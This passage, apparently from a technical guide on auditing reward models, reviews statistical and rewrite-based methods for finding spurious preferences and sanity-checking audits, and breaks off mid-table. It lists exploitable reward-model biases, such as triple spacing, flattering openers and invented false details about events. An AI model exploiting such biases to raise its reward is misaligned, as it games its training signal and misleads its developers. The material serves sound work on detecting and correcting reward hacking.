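Imai and Nakamura tested their method on 4,000 generated biographies of politicians, with simulated ratings. When separability held, the bias was small and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect about 95% of the time. When the feature and the confounding feature overlapped heavily, every method they compared did badly, including their own. Many of their method's propensity scores were close to zero in that case, which is a warning sign. The simulated ratings depended on only two confounding features, so real texts may be harder.

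They also reanalysed the candidate biographies from Fong and Grimmer's 2016 experiment, using keywords to identify military experience. Only 362 of the 5,291 observations had it, and the three methods gave very different estimates:

| Method | Estimated effect of military experience | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Imai and Nakamura's method | +4.9 | 1.9 to 8.6 |
| BERT, using outcome predictions only | −4.3 | −4.3 to −4.2 |
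| Gui and Veitch's method | +45.7 | 33.7 to 57.7 |

The last estimate is implausible for a 100-point scale. It results from a complete loss of overlap, with every observation's propensity score below 0.01 or above 0.99. The first estimate looks much more reasonable and is close to the 3.2 and 4.0 points that Fong and Grimmer found for their two military features. But nobody knows the true effect, so this agreement is only modest support.

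Imai and Nakamura also suggest checking separability by editing only the feature and seeing whether the estimate stays about the same. Editing texts can also break the confounding directly, as described in the next section.

For an audit, the method would fit most naturally with a reward model's scores for single responses, because the theory assumes one text and one outcome per observation. The auditor would then lose the advantage of comparing two responses to the same prompt, since responses to different prompts can differ for reasons unrelated to the feature.

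### Removing the words that define the feature

Neubrander and colleagues deal with overlap by removing the words that define the feature before learning the representation. For headings, this would mean deleting the heading marks. They prove that if the remaining text contains no information about the feature beyond what the confounding features contain, overlap is at least as good as with the confounding features themselves. The propensity score is then an average of the true scores, so it can't be more extreme than they are.

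They compared this with erasing every linear trace of the feature from the representation. In 1,000 simulations with artificial documents, the true effect was 0.5, and they adjusted by weighting documents according to their propensity scores:

| What the adjustment used | Bias | Documents with propensity scores below 0.1 or above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.110 | Not applicable |
| Topics from the full text | 0.090 | 99.98% |
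| Topics from the full text, with linear traces of the feature erased | 0.110 | 0.02% |
| Topics learned after deleting the defining words | 0.009 | 1.7% |

Erasing the traces produced excellent overlap but did not reduce bias. Confounding features help predict the measured feature, so removing everything that predicts that feature also removes the confounders. For example, an auditor who erased all information about headings from an embedding would also erase much of the information about length.

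Deleting the words that define a feature loses word order and context, so for language models Neubrander and colleagues replace those words with a placeholder. The placeholder can reveal whether a text has the feature, because it may appear only in texts that do. They therefore train the model on the masked text but apply it to the original text. Their guarantee no longer fully holds, and they add a training penalty that discourages extreme propensity scores.

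They tested this version on Amazon reviews with simulated outcomes. With a yes-or-no outcome and strong confounding, masking reduced the bias from 0.235 without adjustment to 0.100. Some bias remained even though about 98% of the propensity scores were between 0.1 and 0.9, so good overlap doesn't show that an adjustment has removed the confounding. Masking had the lowest average squared error in three of four settings. In the fourth, a version of Gui and Veitch's method did slightly better, despite having very little overlap.

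Neubrander and colleagues used real complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to estimate the effect of hedged language on the chance of a timely response. The unadjusted difference was −3.3 percentage points, and the masked estimate was −0.6, with a confidence interval from −3.5 to +2.3. They conclude that hedging has no effect, but the interval also includes the unadjusted difference, so "no clear effect" would be safer.

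Masking a feature requires a list of the words or symbols that define it. Heading marks are easy to list, and hedges such as "perhaps" are manageable. But a response can emphasise sustainability throughout without using any particular word, and deleting enough text to hide that emphasis might also delete the evidence that the response is irrelevant, which the auditor needs in order to adjust for irrelevance.

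### Can a reward model learn only the right features?

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*. They propose recovering the features that reflect people's true preferences, separating them from spurious ones, and training a reward model only on the former. They prove that this is possible in two situations.

In the first case, the developer can name and measure a suspected bias, such as length. The theorem assumes that the text contains enough information to recover all the underlying features, and that the spurious features vary enough with the named bias. The method can then recover the "bias-free" features as a group, but not individually.

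The difficulty is that "bias-free" only means statistically independent of the named bias. Suppose a developer names headings as the bias in the constructed example. Length correlates with headings, so the method classes it as spurious and discards it, even though people respond to length. Similarly, a developer who names length would lose thoroughness if thorough answers tend to be longer. The method also keeps any spurious feature unrelated to the named bias. The theorem guarantees independence from the named bias, but not that the method finds the causes of preference.

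The second theorem uses several annotators and doesn't require a named bias. Each annotator responds to some of the features, and the method recovers the features they all share. These are the right ones if every annotator uses all the legitimate features and no spurious feature influences everyone. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that a spurious feature shared by all annotators would be indistinguishable from a genuine one. This is a serious limitation for length, which many people favour.

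Adding annotators makes it more likely that at least one ignores length, but also that at least one ignores a legitimate feature. If each of 100 annotators independently had a 1% chance of ignoring accuracy, the chance that all of them used it would be 37%. The theorem also assumes that each annotator's judgement is a weighted sum of the features, so it doesn't cover features like sustainability, whose effect may depend on the prompt.

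The experiments are encouraging for biases that a developer can name. In one experiment, Ng and colleagues added "Yes, you are right." mostly to correct answers in the training data, then changed how often the phrase appeared with correct answers in the test data. In the worst case, their reward model was 63% accurate, compared with 47% for an ordinary one. In another, they made reviews that mentioned colour positive and reviews that mentioned size negative, and the corresponding figures were 60% and 31%. All the experiments involve a named bias, so the theorem about shared features remains untested.

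## Rewriting responses to test the reward model directly

Statistical adjustment estimates how a response would have scored without its headings. With a reward model, an auditor can delete the headings and score the response again. People can't provide that comparison so easily, because someone who has judged the original will remember it when they see the edited version, and a different person has different tastes. A reward model doesn't retain earlier responses, so it can score both versions independently.

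Rewriting also separates features that usually occur together. In the constructed example, headings had an excess win rate of 7.2 points only because they tended to appear in longer responses. If a reward model responds to length but not to headings, adding headings without changing the length won't change its scores.

### The average reward difference

Suppose an auditor has n responses, each in two versions that differ only in one feature. The average reward difference is

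$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[r(x_i, y_i^{+}) - r(x_i, y_i^{-})\big]$$

where y⁺ is the version with the feature, y⁻ is the version without it, and x is the prompt. Here is a constructed example in which the auditor adds "Great question!" to five responses:

| Prompt (constructed example) | Score without praise | Score with praise | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a wine stain | 1.2 | 1.9 | +0.7 |
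| Mend a bicycle puncture | 0.4 | 1.3 | +0.9 |
| Explain photosynthesis | 2.1 | 2.5 | +0.4 |
| Translate a legal letter | 1.6 | 1.5 | −0.1 |
| Plan a birthday party | −0.3 | 0.8 | +1.1 |
| Average | 1.0 | 1.6 | +0.6 |

The differences have a standard error of about 0.21. It would have been about 0.51 if the two columns had come from ten unrelated responses, because some responses score much higher than others for reasons other than praise. Comparing each response with its own rewrite removes most of that variation.

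Each reward model has its own scale, so a difference of 0.6 may be large for one model and small for another. An auditor who compares models can divide each difference by the standard deviation of that model's scores.

### An evolutionary search for biases

Wang and colleagues used the average reward difference both to guide a search for biases and to test the biases it found. They counted a feature as a bias if adding it raised the reward model's score on average but a judge preferred the version without it. As a cheap substitute for human judges, they used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic. The reward model was Skywork-V2-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 rankings at the time.

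They ran a separate search for each of 20 topics, such as Python debugging or requests for help with unethical behaviour, using prompts written by language models. Each search has four steps:

1. Six open-weight language models answer the prompts, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. Another language model reads several answers to the same prompt and proposes features that are more common in the high-scoring ones. The researchers reverse the scores it sees, so that it looks for signs of a poor answer.
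3. GPT-5-mini rewrites answers to add each proposed feature. The reward model and the judge then compare the rewritten answers with the originals.
4. The search keeps the features that best combine a higher reward with a low opinion from the judge. A language model writes four variations of each, and the process repeats.

Each topic's search covered 320 candidates over five rounds, and up to ten went on to validation. Validation used new prompts and two more rewriting models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast. Wang and colleagues pooled the results from the three rewriters and kept a candidate if both the reward model's preference and the judge's dislike were significant at p < 0.05 after a Bonferroni correction. They then removed duplicates and features that people wouldn't mind. This left 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics, and they committed to testing these 17 on a third, unseen set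 of prompts.

### Why seven of the 17 candidates failed the final test

On the test set, 13 of the 17 candidates were significant for the reward model, and 10 of those were also significant for the judge. The other seven were not necessarily false discoveries, because the final test was stricter than validation. The significance threshold fell from 0.05 to 0.01, and a candidate now needed support from at least two of the three rewriters separately.

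The four candidates that failed for the reward model had these average reward differences:

| Candidate | GPT-5-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a "Notes" section to code documentation | +0.77 | +0.56 | +0.26 |
| Claims to have searched for the answer | +2.68 | +0.19 | +0.67 |
| Uses vocabulary from cognitive psychology | +2.22 | +0.42 | +0.24 |
| Uses long bullet points for TikTok ideas | +6.37 | +0.27 | +0.99 |

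All 12 estimates are positive. Judging by their confidence intervals, all four candidates would probably have passed for the reward model if the researchers had pooled the rewriters again.

GPT-5-mini also gives the largest estimate in every row. Across all 17 candidates, it does so for 12, when about six would be expected if the three rewriters were interchangeable. GPT-5-mini may make stronger edits. But it was also the only rewriter used during the search, so the search would have favoured features for which its edits happened to make other changes that raised the reward. New prompts can't reveal this form of overfitting if the same model rewrites the answers. An auditor should therefore keep at least one rewriter, as well as some of the data, out of the discovery stage.

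At least one feature that failed the judge test looks like a finding that didn't replicate. For "Hope this helps!" to pass validation, the judge must have chosen answers ending in the phrase less than half the time, but on the test set it chose them 50% of the time with every rewriter. The reward model still favoured the phrase by about 0.9 with all three. An auditor who only wants to know what affects the reward model's score should keep this result, even though it no longer counts as a bias under Wang and colleagues' definition.

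### Triple spacing

The strangest of the ten confirmed biases was a preference for three spaces between words in answers to political questions. The search found it by accident, after a typo in one of the sampled answers led the language model to propose "minor spelling or typographical errors". Typos lowered the reward model's score, and the next variation, repeated words, lowered it more, but extra spaces between words raised it by 0.91.

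On the test set, triple spacing raised the score by 1.00 to 1.27, depending on the rewriter, while the judge preferred it in only 2% of pairs. The close agreement between rewriters makes sense because adding spaces leaves little room for other changes, and a short program could make exactly the same edit.

Wang and colleagues then tried triple spacing on all 20 topics:

| Topic | Average reward difference from triple spacing |
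|---|---|
| Affirming a conspiracy theory | +2.37 |
| Questions about the model's consciousness | +2.31 |
| Medical advice | +1.09 |
| How-to guides | +0.25 |
| Python debugging | −2.20 |
| Explaining a scientific concept | −2.34 |
| Drafting a workplace email | −3.68 |

Triple spacing raised the reward on 13 topics and lowered it on seven, with an average effect of about +0.07 over all 20. An auditor who tested it on an even mixture of these topics would have found almost no effect, although it strongly affects the reward in both directions. The effects of more ordinary features can also depend on the topic. Lists had an average effect of +0.02 on a broad mixture of prompts but +2.30 on requests for how-to guides.

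A bias may also be broader than its description. For questions about made-up events, the search found that the reward model preferred invented quotations from officials. Wang and colleagues suspected a more general preference, so they wrote their own description, which covered specific but false details about the event. Including such details raised the score by 2.52, about twice as much as including the quotations did.

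### Could the search have missed important biases?

Wang and colleagues estimated recall, the share of real biases that a method finds, by planting biases for three features that a simple pattern search can detect: opening with a word such as "Sure", using section headers, and using lists. Whenever a response had the feature, they added a fixed amount to the reward and subtracted the same amount from the score of the model acting as judge. They also added random noise to both. They then checked whether the language model proposed the planted feature.

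The model often found the planted bias, even when the noise in the scores was much larger. This is encouraging but also suspicious, because scores that noisy contain little information about the feature. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model also proposes features that don't separate high scores from low ones. It may suggest openings like "Sure" partly because they are easy to notice. Success with familiar features is therefore weak evidence that the method would find an unfamiliar one.

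Recall depended heavily on how often the feature appeared in the sampled responses, and it was highest when many responses had the feature and many didn't. The language model can't detect a feature that never appears in the sample, although later variations may lead to it, as they did with triple spacing. The test used ten trials per condition and covered only the step that proposes features, so it doesn't measure recall for the whole search.

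Evidence that the evolutionary part helps is also weak. With the same total of 320 candidates, five rounds of variation did better than three, and three did better than proposing all the candidates at once. But the researchers ran each version only once, and only six topics produced results they could compare.

### Features that predict labels but don't affect the model

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) keep labels out of the proposal stage and use edits only at the end. They study text classifiers rather than reward models. In their main task, a classifier decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither.

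Ravuru and Srivastava had a language model read examples without their labels and propose surface patterns, each written as a short rule that a computer can run, such as "the second sentence contains a negation". After removing duplicates and faulty rules, they tested 172 of the original 625 candidates for association with the labels on one part of the data, controlling the false discovery rate. They tested the rules that passed again on held-out data and selected ten.

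Next, they checked whether two trained classifiers, BERT and a later variant called RoBERTa, seemed to use these features on unedited examples. For a feature associated with contradiction, they counted how often each classifier wrongly predicted contradiction on examples that had the feature but were not contradictions. All ten features passed this check for both classifiers.

In the last stage, GPT-4o rewrites an example to remove the feature, the rule confirms that the feature is gone, and a different language model checks that the correct label hasn't changed. If the classifier relied on the feature, its probability for the associated label should fall. By this test, BERT relied on nine of the ten features and RoBERTa on six, with the same results across three training runs. The edits therefore didn't confirm four of the features that RoBERTa had seemed to rely on in the check on unedited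 examples.

The feature that failed for both classifiers had the strongest association with the labels. When the first sentence contained a word like "always" and the second a word like "never", the odds of a contradiction were ten times as high as otherwise. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a model doesn't necessarily use a feature that is strongly associated with the labels. That is right in general, but this feature is a weak example because removing it lowered BERT's probability by an average of 7.4 points, more than for two features that passed. It appeared in only 1% of contradictions, so there may have been too few examples for a significant result.

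The results for sentiment are more convincing. Words such as "superb" and "stupid" strongly predicted whether a film review was positive, but when GPT-4o removed them without changing the sentiment, BERT's predictions barely changed. None of the 13 features tested on two datasets passed. BERT had presumably also learned to recognise sentiment from the rest of the review.

If a text has several of the features, an edit usually removes all of them, so the measured effect is an upper limit on each feature's own effect. On a dataset of toxic comments, all ten features passed when removed together, but one failed for BERT when removed alone.

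Ravuru and Srivastava also applied the discovery and validation stages to RewardBench 2. In its safety questions, responses with an apologetic refusal were far more likely to be the preferred ones (odds ratio 161). They write that the method recovers "known reward-model biases", but they didn't test any reward model on this dataset, so the result shows only that a reward model could do well on these questions by favouring apologies.

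### Comparing rewrites with rewrites of rewrites

A language model asked to change one feature usually changes other things as well. If it also corrects typos, an auditor may mistake the effect of better spelling for the effect of the feature.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, demonstrated this with film reviews. They added typos only to reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to change the opening so that it began with a consonant. The first letter shouldn't affect a reward model's score. One review gave these results:

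| Version | Begins with a vowel | Has typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

When GPT-4o changed whether the text began with a vowel, it also fixed the typos. Comparing the original with the rewrite therefore wrongly suggests that beginning with a vowel lowers the score by 2.0, when the typos explain the whole difference. To correct for this, Reber and colleagues ask GPT-4o to rewrite the text again and restore the original feature. Both rewrites have correct spelling, so comparing them gives the correct effect, zero. Over the whole dataset, the error in the single-rewrite estimate grew as the researchers added more typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

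The method works under two assumptions. Write the score as

$$r = f(\text{feature}, \text{unchanged content}) + h(\text{side effects})$$

The first assumption is that side effects add to the score separately, as in this formula, so their contribution doesn't depend on whether the feature is present. The second is that rewriting produces the same side effects on average in both directions. If both hold, the side-effect term h has the same average in both rewritten versions, so it cancels on average when the auditor subtracts one score from the other.

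The second assumption can fail. In one dataset, a response with no clear sentiment asked whether the user wanted clothes "perfectly square". After GPT-4o rewrote it to be positive and then negative, it asked whether they were "frustratingly square". The negative rewrite introduced this odd wording, so it wouldn't cancel. Features like refusal are harder still, because turning a refusal into a helpful answer also adds information.

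Double rewriting changed the results for real reward models too. In one example, lengthening a sloppily written answer about video games raised its score from 0.117 to 0.155. Shortening it again lowered the score only to 0.147, so most of the gain came from cleaner writing. For length, complexity and helpfulness, the estimates from double rewrites were much smaller than the raw differences between natural responses with and without the feature. Reber and colleagues suggest that length bias may be mainly an artefact of those raw comparisons. This may be true of the few models they tested, but Fein and colleagues still found problems with length in 2026.

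The correction cost only about $60 in 2024 for 25,000 film reviews, each rewritten twice. It also gives separate estimates of the effect of adding a feature to responses that lack it and of removing it from responses that have it. The two estimates can differ substantially, so an auditor should report both.

To save money, Wang and colleagues used the original answer as the version without the feature, so their estimates include any side effects of a single rewrite. They told the rewriting models to leave mistakes alone and required agreement between models from three companies. Requiring agreement reduces the influence of any one model's habits, but it doesn't help if all three tend to tidy up the text. Using the original this way can also make an effect look too small, because the original may already have the feature. For one of the confirmed biases, praising vigilance in replies about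 conspiracy theories, a third of the originals already did.

### Steering a language model and adjusting for side effects

A researcher can change a language model's internal activations while it writes, instead of describing a feature in words. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) do this with sparse autoencoders in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*. They choose a feature, such as one for insults, and add its direction to the activations at each step. Varying the strength of this addition produces replies in which the feature ranges from weak to strong.

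Steering can have large side effects. A model was asked to reply to a resident who wanted to ban leaf blowers. Without steering, it supported the ban. With moderate steering towards insults, it politely argued against the ban, and with strong steering it mocked the resident. Comparing people's reactions to the first and last replies wouldn't show whether they were responding to the insults or the change of position.

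Feldman and colleagues therefore use embeddings to adjust for the rest of the text. Adjusting for the full embedding would destroy overlap, so they predict each number in the embedding from the feature's strength and keep only the part the prediction doesn't explain. A simpler version drops the embedding's first principal component, the direction in which the texts vary most.

In simulations with a true effect of 5, adjusting for full embeddings gave an average error of about 4. Using the remaining part reduced the error to between 1.2 and 1.6, depending on the language model, and dropping the first component reduced it to between 1.0 and 1.2. But for features that respond poorly to steering, the number-by-number version sometimes gave very large errors, averaging 379 with one language model.

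These simulations favoured the method, because Feldman and colleagues generated the outcomes from the same adjusted embeddings that they then used as controls. They had already removed what the feature could predict from those embeddings, so the simulated outcomes probably contained little confounding. The results show that adjusting for a full embedding can do serious harm and that the method avoids most of it, but they don't show that the method removes real confounding. The simulations by Neubrander and colleagues give reason to doubt that it does, since erasing linear traces of a feature also erased the confounding features.

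Feldman and colleagues didn't test a reward model, but an auditor could score the steered texts with one. I expect steering to be most useful for features that are hard to describe in an instruction. Double rewriting is simpler for features like headings or praise, and it doesn't need access to a language model's activations.

### Training a model to explain scores

*RewardExplainer* uses rewrites to train a language model to explain why one response scored higher than another. For each explanation, a rewriter adds the proposed feature to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if the first edit raises the score and the second lowers it. Training then makes the model more likely to produce explanations that pass and less likely to produce ones that fail.

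Testing both adding and removing a feature gives some protection against side effects of the rewriting. If a rewriter improves the writing whatever it is asked to do, adding a feature with no effect will raise the score, so the feature will seem to pass. But removing the feature will also raise the score, so it will fail the second test.

On 300 pairs of responses not used in training, 48.4% of the trained model's explanations passed in both directions for one reward model, compared with 35.6% for GPT-4o. About 25% would pass if every edit raised or lowered the score at random. The training clearly helps, but more than half of the explanations still fail.

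Passing doesn't prove an explanation is right either. One explanation was that the reward model prefers responses that answer the question before giving context. The prompt was "Why can cattle fly?", and the lower-scoring response was muddled about whether cattle have wings. The rewriter added "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start, and the score rose from 0.3 to 3.0. The edit moved the answer to the front, but it also made the response clearer and more accurate.

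In a more revealing example, two responses to the problem 2v − 24 + 26 = 0 were both wrong. One gave 24 with several steps of working, and the other gave 4 with no working, but the correct answer is −1. The reward model preferred the response with the steps, and removing them lowered that response's score by 3.6.

The researchers also used the explanations to retrain reward models. They found that one model had six suspicious preferences, including for padding and overly polished language, and added these features to the rejected responses in new training pairs. Training on these pairs raised the model's score on a test of resistance to reward hacking from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the explanations.

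### Do effects on edited text carry over to natural responses?

A rewrite shows how the reward model scores an edited response, which may be unlike anything a language model would write. Many of the examples Wang and colleagues published start from a very short refusal. In one, a user asks for confirmation that aircraft trails are part of a plot, and the original response is "I can't help with that." The rewrite adds a suggestion to see a mental health professional if the topic is causing distress. This kind of addition raised the score by 2.5 to 3.2 on average, but almost any sentence added to such a short refusal might have raised it.

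Adding a suggestion to a response also makes the response longer, so an auditor can compare the result with a placebo edit, which adds a neutral sentence of about the same length. If the placebo raises the score by 2.0 and the suggestion raises it by 2.8, only 0.8 of the increase is specific to the suggestion. The auditor should also start with responses written by the language model that the reward model will train, on the prompts that language model will receive, because the effect of an edit can depend heavily on both the responses and the prompts.

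The auditor can also check the rewrite results against natural pairs. If a feature raises the score in rewrites and has a positive excess win rate in natural pairs labeled by the reward model, the two results support each other, because natural pairs are subject to confounding while rewrites are subject to side effects of the rewriting. If the results disagree, the auditor should read examples of both before reporting either. For a feature like triple spacing, there may be no natural pairs to compare.

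Even if a feature really affects the reward for natural responses, it may not change what a language model learns. Wang and colleagues note that a bias may never affect training if the language model hardly ever produces the feature. Reber and colleagues also say it is unclear how a reward model's sensitivity to a feature affects the behaviour of a language model trained with it.

An auditor can get some evidence with little compute by sampling several responses to each prompt, keeping the one with the highest score, and checking whether the feature becomes more common. In a constructed example, 10% of responses contain praise, praise adds 0.6 to the score, and scores for the same prompt otherwise have a standard deviation of 2. If the auditor keeps the best of 16 responses, about 15% of the selected ones will contain praise. Reinforcement learning can optimize for the score much more strongly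 than this, so a small increase here doesn't rule out a large one after training. A confounding feature could also cause the increase, so the auditor still needs the rewrites to show that praise itself raises the score.

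## Testing the whole procedure where the answer is known

A bug can let labels into the codebook even when the auditor follows every step in order. To look for such errors, the auditor can run the whole procedure on cases where they know the answer. They can shuffle the labels, analyse a network with random weights, or plant a feature and see whether the procedure finds it. Kriegeskorte and colleagues did a similar check by putting random numbers through their analysis of brain scans.

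### Shuffling the labels and rerunning everything

Shuffling breaks every connection between the responses and the labels, so a sound procedure should find nothing except by chance. For preference pairs it takes four steps:

1. Toss a coin for each pair to decide which response counts as the winner, and leave the texts alone.
2. Rerun every step that uses the labels, including discovery, codebook revisions and selection.
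3. Record the main result, such as the largest excess win rate.
4. Repeat with new coin tosses, and compare the real result with the shuffled ones.

The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1+b}{1+B}$$

where B is the number of shuffles and b is the number that gave a result at least as large as the real one. The added 1s count the real labels as one more possible arrangement, so p can't be zero, which gives *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) its title. With 20 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.048.

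Suppose none of the 200 features in the constructed example has a real effect, and the top one has an excess win rate of 3.3 points. An auditor who shuffles only at the last step keeps this feature and measures it again with shuffled labels. Only about 0.3% of the shuffled estimates are at least 3.3 points from zero, so the false effect looks highly significant. The comparison is unfair because the real result is the largest of 200 estimates, while each shuffled result is a single estimate. If the auditor instead measures all 200 features after each shuffle and records the largest estimate, about half of the shuffled results reach 3.3 points, so the p-value is about 0.5.

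Leaving out an earlier step causes the same problem. Suppose the auditor had also kept the strongest of ten independent versions of each codebook:

| What the auditor repeats after each shuffle (constructed example) | Excess needed for p < 0.05 | Chance that the top feature passes with no real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring the top feature | 2.2 points | Nearly 100% |
| Ranking the 200 final codebooks | 4.1 points | 40% |
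| Choosing among the versions, then ranking | 4.7 points | 5% |

*Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026) measured this error for predictive models when there was nothing real to find. Shuffling after choosing the best candidate model gave a significant result 10% of the time with four candidates and 24% with eight. Repeating the search in every shuffle kept the rates at 3.3% and 4.0%.

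Steps that don't use the labels need to run only once. *Excess Separability* (2026), which presents a method for detecting whether a language model has trained on a benchmark, saves computation this way but still picks the best layer again for each shuffle. An auditor who uses the autoencoder of Movva and colleagues can train it once and repeat only the regressions and the ranking.

Shuffling also helps when nobody can count the hypotheses, as when a language model reads labeled pairs and proposes principles. The auditor can give the model shuffled pairs and see how strong its best principle looks. This is harder when a person proposed the principles, because someone else would have to repeat the work on shuffled pairs without knowing they were shuffled.

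The coin tosses have to match how the data are grouped. In the earlier variation where one annotator produced the whole 5-point excess for lists, tossing a coin for each pair makes 5 points look far too large to be chance. Tossing one coin for each annotator, to reverse all or none of that person's choices, usually gives shuffled results around +5 or −5, so the real result is unremarkable. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026), which trains classifiers on language models' activations, also relabels all the items from one scenario the same way.

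The auditor should also shuffle the labels before copying any data. In Kirin's first probe, each pair supplied two rows of data. Assigning labels with one coin toss per pair would probably have exposed the leak by producing accuracy well above 50% on meaningless labels. A separate toss for each row would have hidden the leak, because the two rows' labels would no longer have been related.

If the audit splits the data, the auditor can run the full procedure on 100 shuffled datasets and count how many end with a significant feature. At a 5% threshold, about five should. A count of 11 or more would happen by chance only about 1% of the time, so it would suggest a leak.

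A procedure can pass this control and still give wrong answers. Shuffling can't detect confounding, because it also breaks the link between length and the labels. The confounded excess of 7.2 points for headings would therefore still stand out against the shuffled results. Shuffling also can't detect a wrong description, or a language model that tends to say the winning response has a feature it lacks.

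### Running the procedure on a random network

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found voxels that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it didn't correct for the number of voxels tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends similarly testing an analysis of neural networks by running it on a network that can't have learned what the analyst is looking for.

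The paper's first demonstration uses BERT with random weights and 300 sentences from film reviews. The researchers averaged the activations over each sentence, split each layer into principal components, and tested whether each component correlated with sentiment. Some of the correlations had p-values below 0.05, and a simple classifier trained on the activations also did better than guessing. The researchers expect that none of the correlations would be significant after a correction for multiple tests.

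The correction wouldn't rule out the classifier's result, because even a network with random weights turns different words into different activations, and a classifier can use these to recover some of the information in the words. The researchers therefore compare a trained network with random versions of itself instead of with guessing, using the same p-value formula. In a larger test with 1,000 sentences, every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment better than guessing, but none did significantly better than 100 random versions. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random versions.

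They also tried to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using Pythia-160m, a small language model. The word embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 38%, and the final layers of the trained network did significantly better than the random ones. The trained layers therefore improved the predictions, but by much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

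An auditor can also rerun an audit on copies of the reward model with random weights. A random network's scores still depend on the text, so adding headings may really change them. If a feature has a similar effect in the trained model and the random copies, the effect is real, but the auditor can't attribute it to training. If only the trained model shows the effect, it could come from pretraining or from preference data. To distinguish between these, the auditor could keep the pretrained network and randomise only the scoring layer, using many copies because each random layer would favour different features.

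*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four kinds of failure, all of which can occur in reward model audits:

- **Estimation error:** the result depends on the sample, the random seed or the number of tests, as with the largest of 200 false effects.
- **Misspecification:** even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly. A list of 32 features that leaves most of a reward model's advantage over guessing unexplained may be an example.
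- **Non-identifiability:** incompatible explanations fit equally well. In the paper's example, two parts of a network each copy the input, and either is enough to produce the output, so an analyst could name either one as the mechanism.
- **A mismatch between measurement and claim:** the analyst measures one thing and reports another, such as reporting an excess win rate as proof that the reward model uses a feature.

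Ordinary statistical practice deals with estimation error, and random networks help with mismatched claims. Neither shows which of several equally good explanations is right, which is the deeper problem according to the paper.

### Interpretable features in untrained networks

Sparse autoencoders can produce sensible-looking features from networks that have learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of them with random weights. Another language model described each feature, then used the description to predict which tokens would activate it. At the largest size, these predictions were about as good for the random versions as for the trained model. They fell to near chance only when the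 researchers replaced each token's embedding with new random numbers every time the token appeared.

Features in random networks tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens, while those in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score doesn't show that autoencoders find something extra in trained networks, not that they find nothing extra. In an audit, a feature that is active on the word "sorry" could get an excellent description even if it came from a random network. A feature that is active on refusals in any wording would be better evidence of learning.

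Later work mostly agrees about the description scores. *SAEBench* (2025) repeated the comparison on a one-billion-parameter Pythia model and found only slightly higher scores for the trained network than for the random one. The trained network did much better when a few features had to identify a known concept. Part of this lead comes from the network rather than the autoencoder, because classifiers that read the activations directly were 94% accurate on the trained network and 84% on the random one. Of two further measures, one favoured the trained network and the other the random one, but Chanin, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, finds both too unreliable to use. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that autoencoders reconstructed activations about equally well for trained and untrained versions of the 70-million-parameter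 Pythia.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model, holding parts of it at or near random values and training the rest. The partly random autoencoder's features scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained one. Before citing a high fidelity score as evidence that a feature is meaningful, an auditor should find out what a partly random autoencoder would score.

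### Planting a feature

Shuffled labels can show how often a procedure raises false alarms, but not what it misses. For that, the auditor needs a feature that is certainly there:

1. Choose an arbitrary mark that a short program can add, such as an unusual symbol at the end of a response.
2. Have someone outside the audit add it to one response in 10% of the pairs, choosing the winner in 55% of them. The mark then has a true excess win rate of 5 points.
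3. Make another copy of the data where a coin toss decides which response gets the mark, so that its true effect is zero.
4. Audit both copies without knowing which is which, then repeat with other marks and other strengths.

An arbitrary mark is better than a familiar feature because a language model might propose a familiar one without any evidence. The recall test by Wang and colleagues has this weakness.

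In the constructed example, an even split detects a real effect of 5 points about 56% of the time, so missing one planted mark proves little. If the auditor plants one mark in each of 20 separate runs and the procedure finds about 11, it is doing as well as the data allow. If it finds only two, the discovery step is probably missing the marks. If it repeatedly reports marks that have no effect, it is failing to screen out chance results.

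Autoencoders can lose features in this way. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more frequent than others. Three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all from the most frequent, even though they explained about 71% of the variation in the activations. Movva and colleagues' autoencoder, like one of these three, selects activations across a whole batch. It has only 32 features, so the percentages may not apply, but the result is a good reason to plant rare marks as well as common ones.

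### Footnote marks planted in jokes

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, collected written criteria that predict which texts people prefer. They audited these criteria to remove spurious ones, which reflect things like posting time instead of quality, using several statistical tests followed by a language model's judgement. To test the audit, they planted a feature.

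They added a footnote mark to 55% of popular jokes from Reddit and 15% of unpopular ones. Then they wrote two criteria that detected the mark, one describing it literally and the other disguising it as "typographic closure after the punchline". As controls, they used two genuine criteria, one of which was whether the joke has a clear reveal.

| Test | Planted criteria (disguised, literal) | Genuine controls | Flagged if |
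|---|---|---|---|
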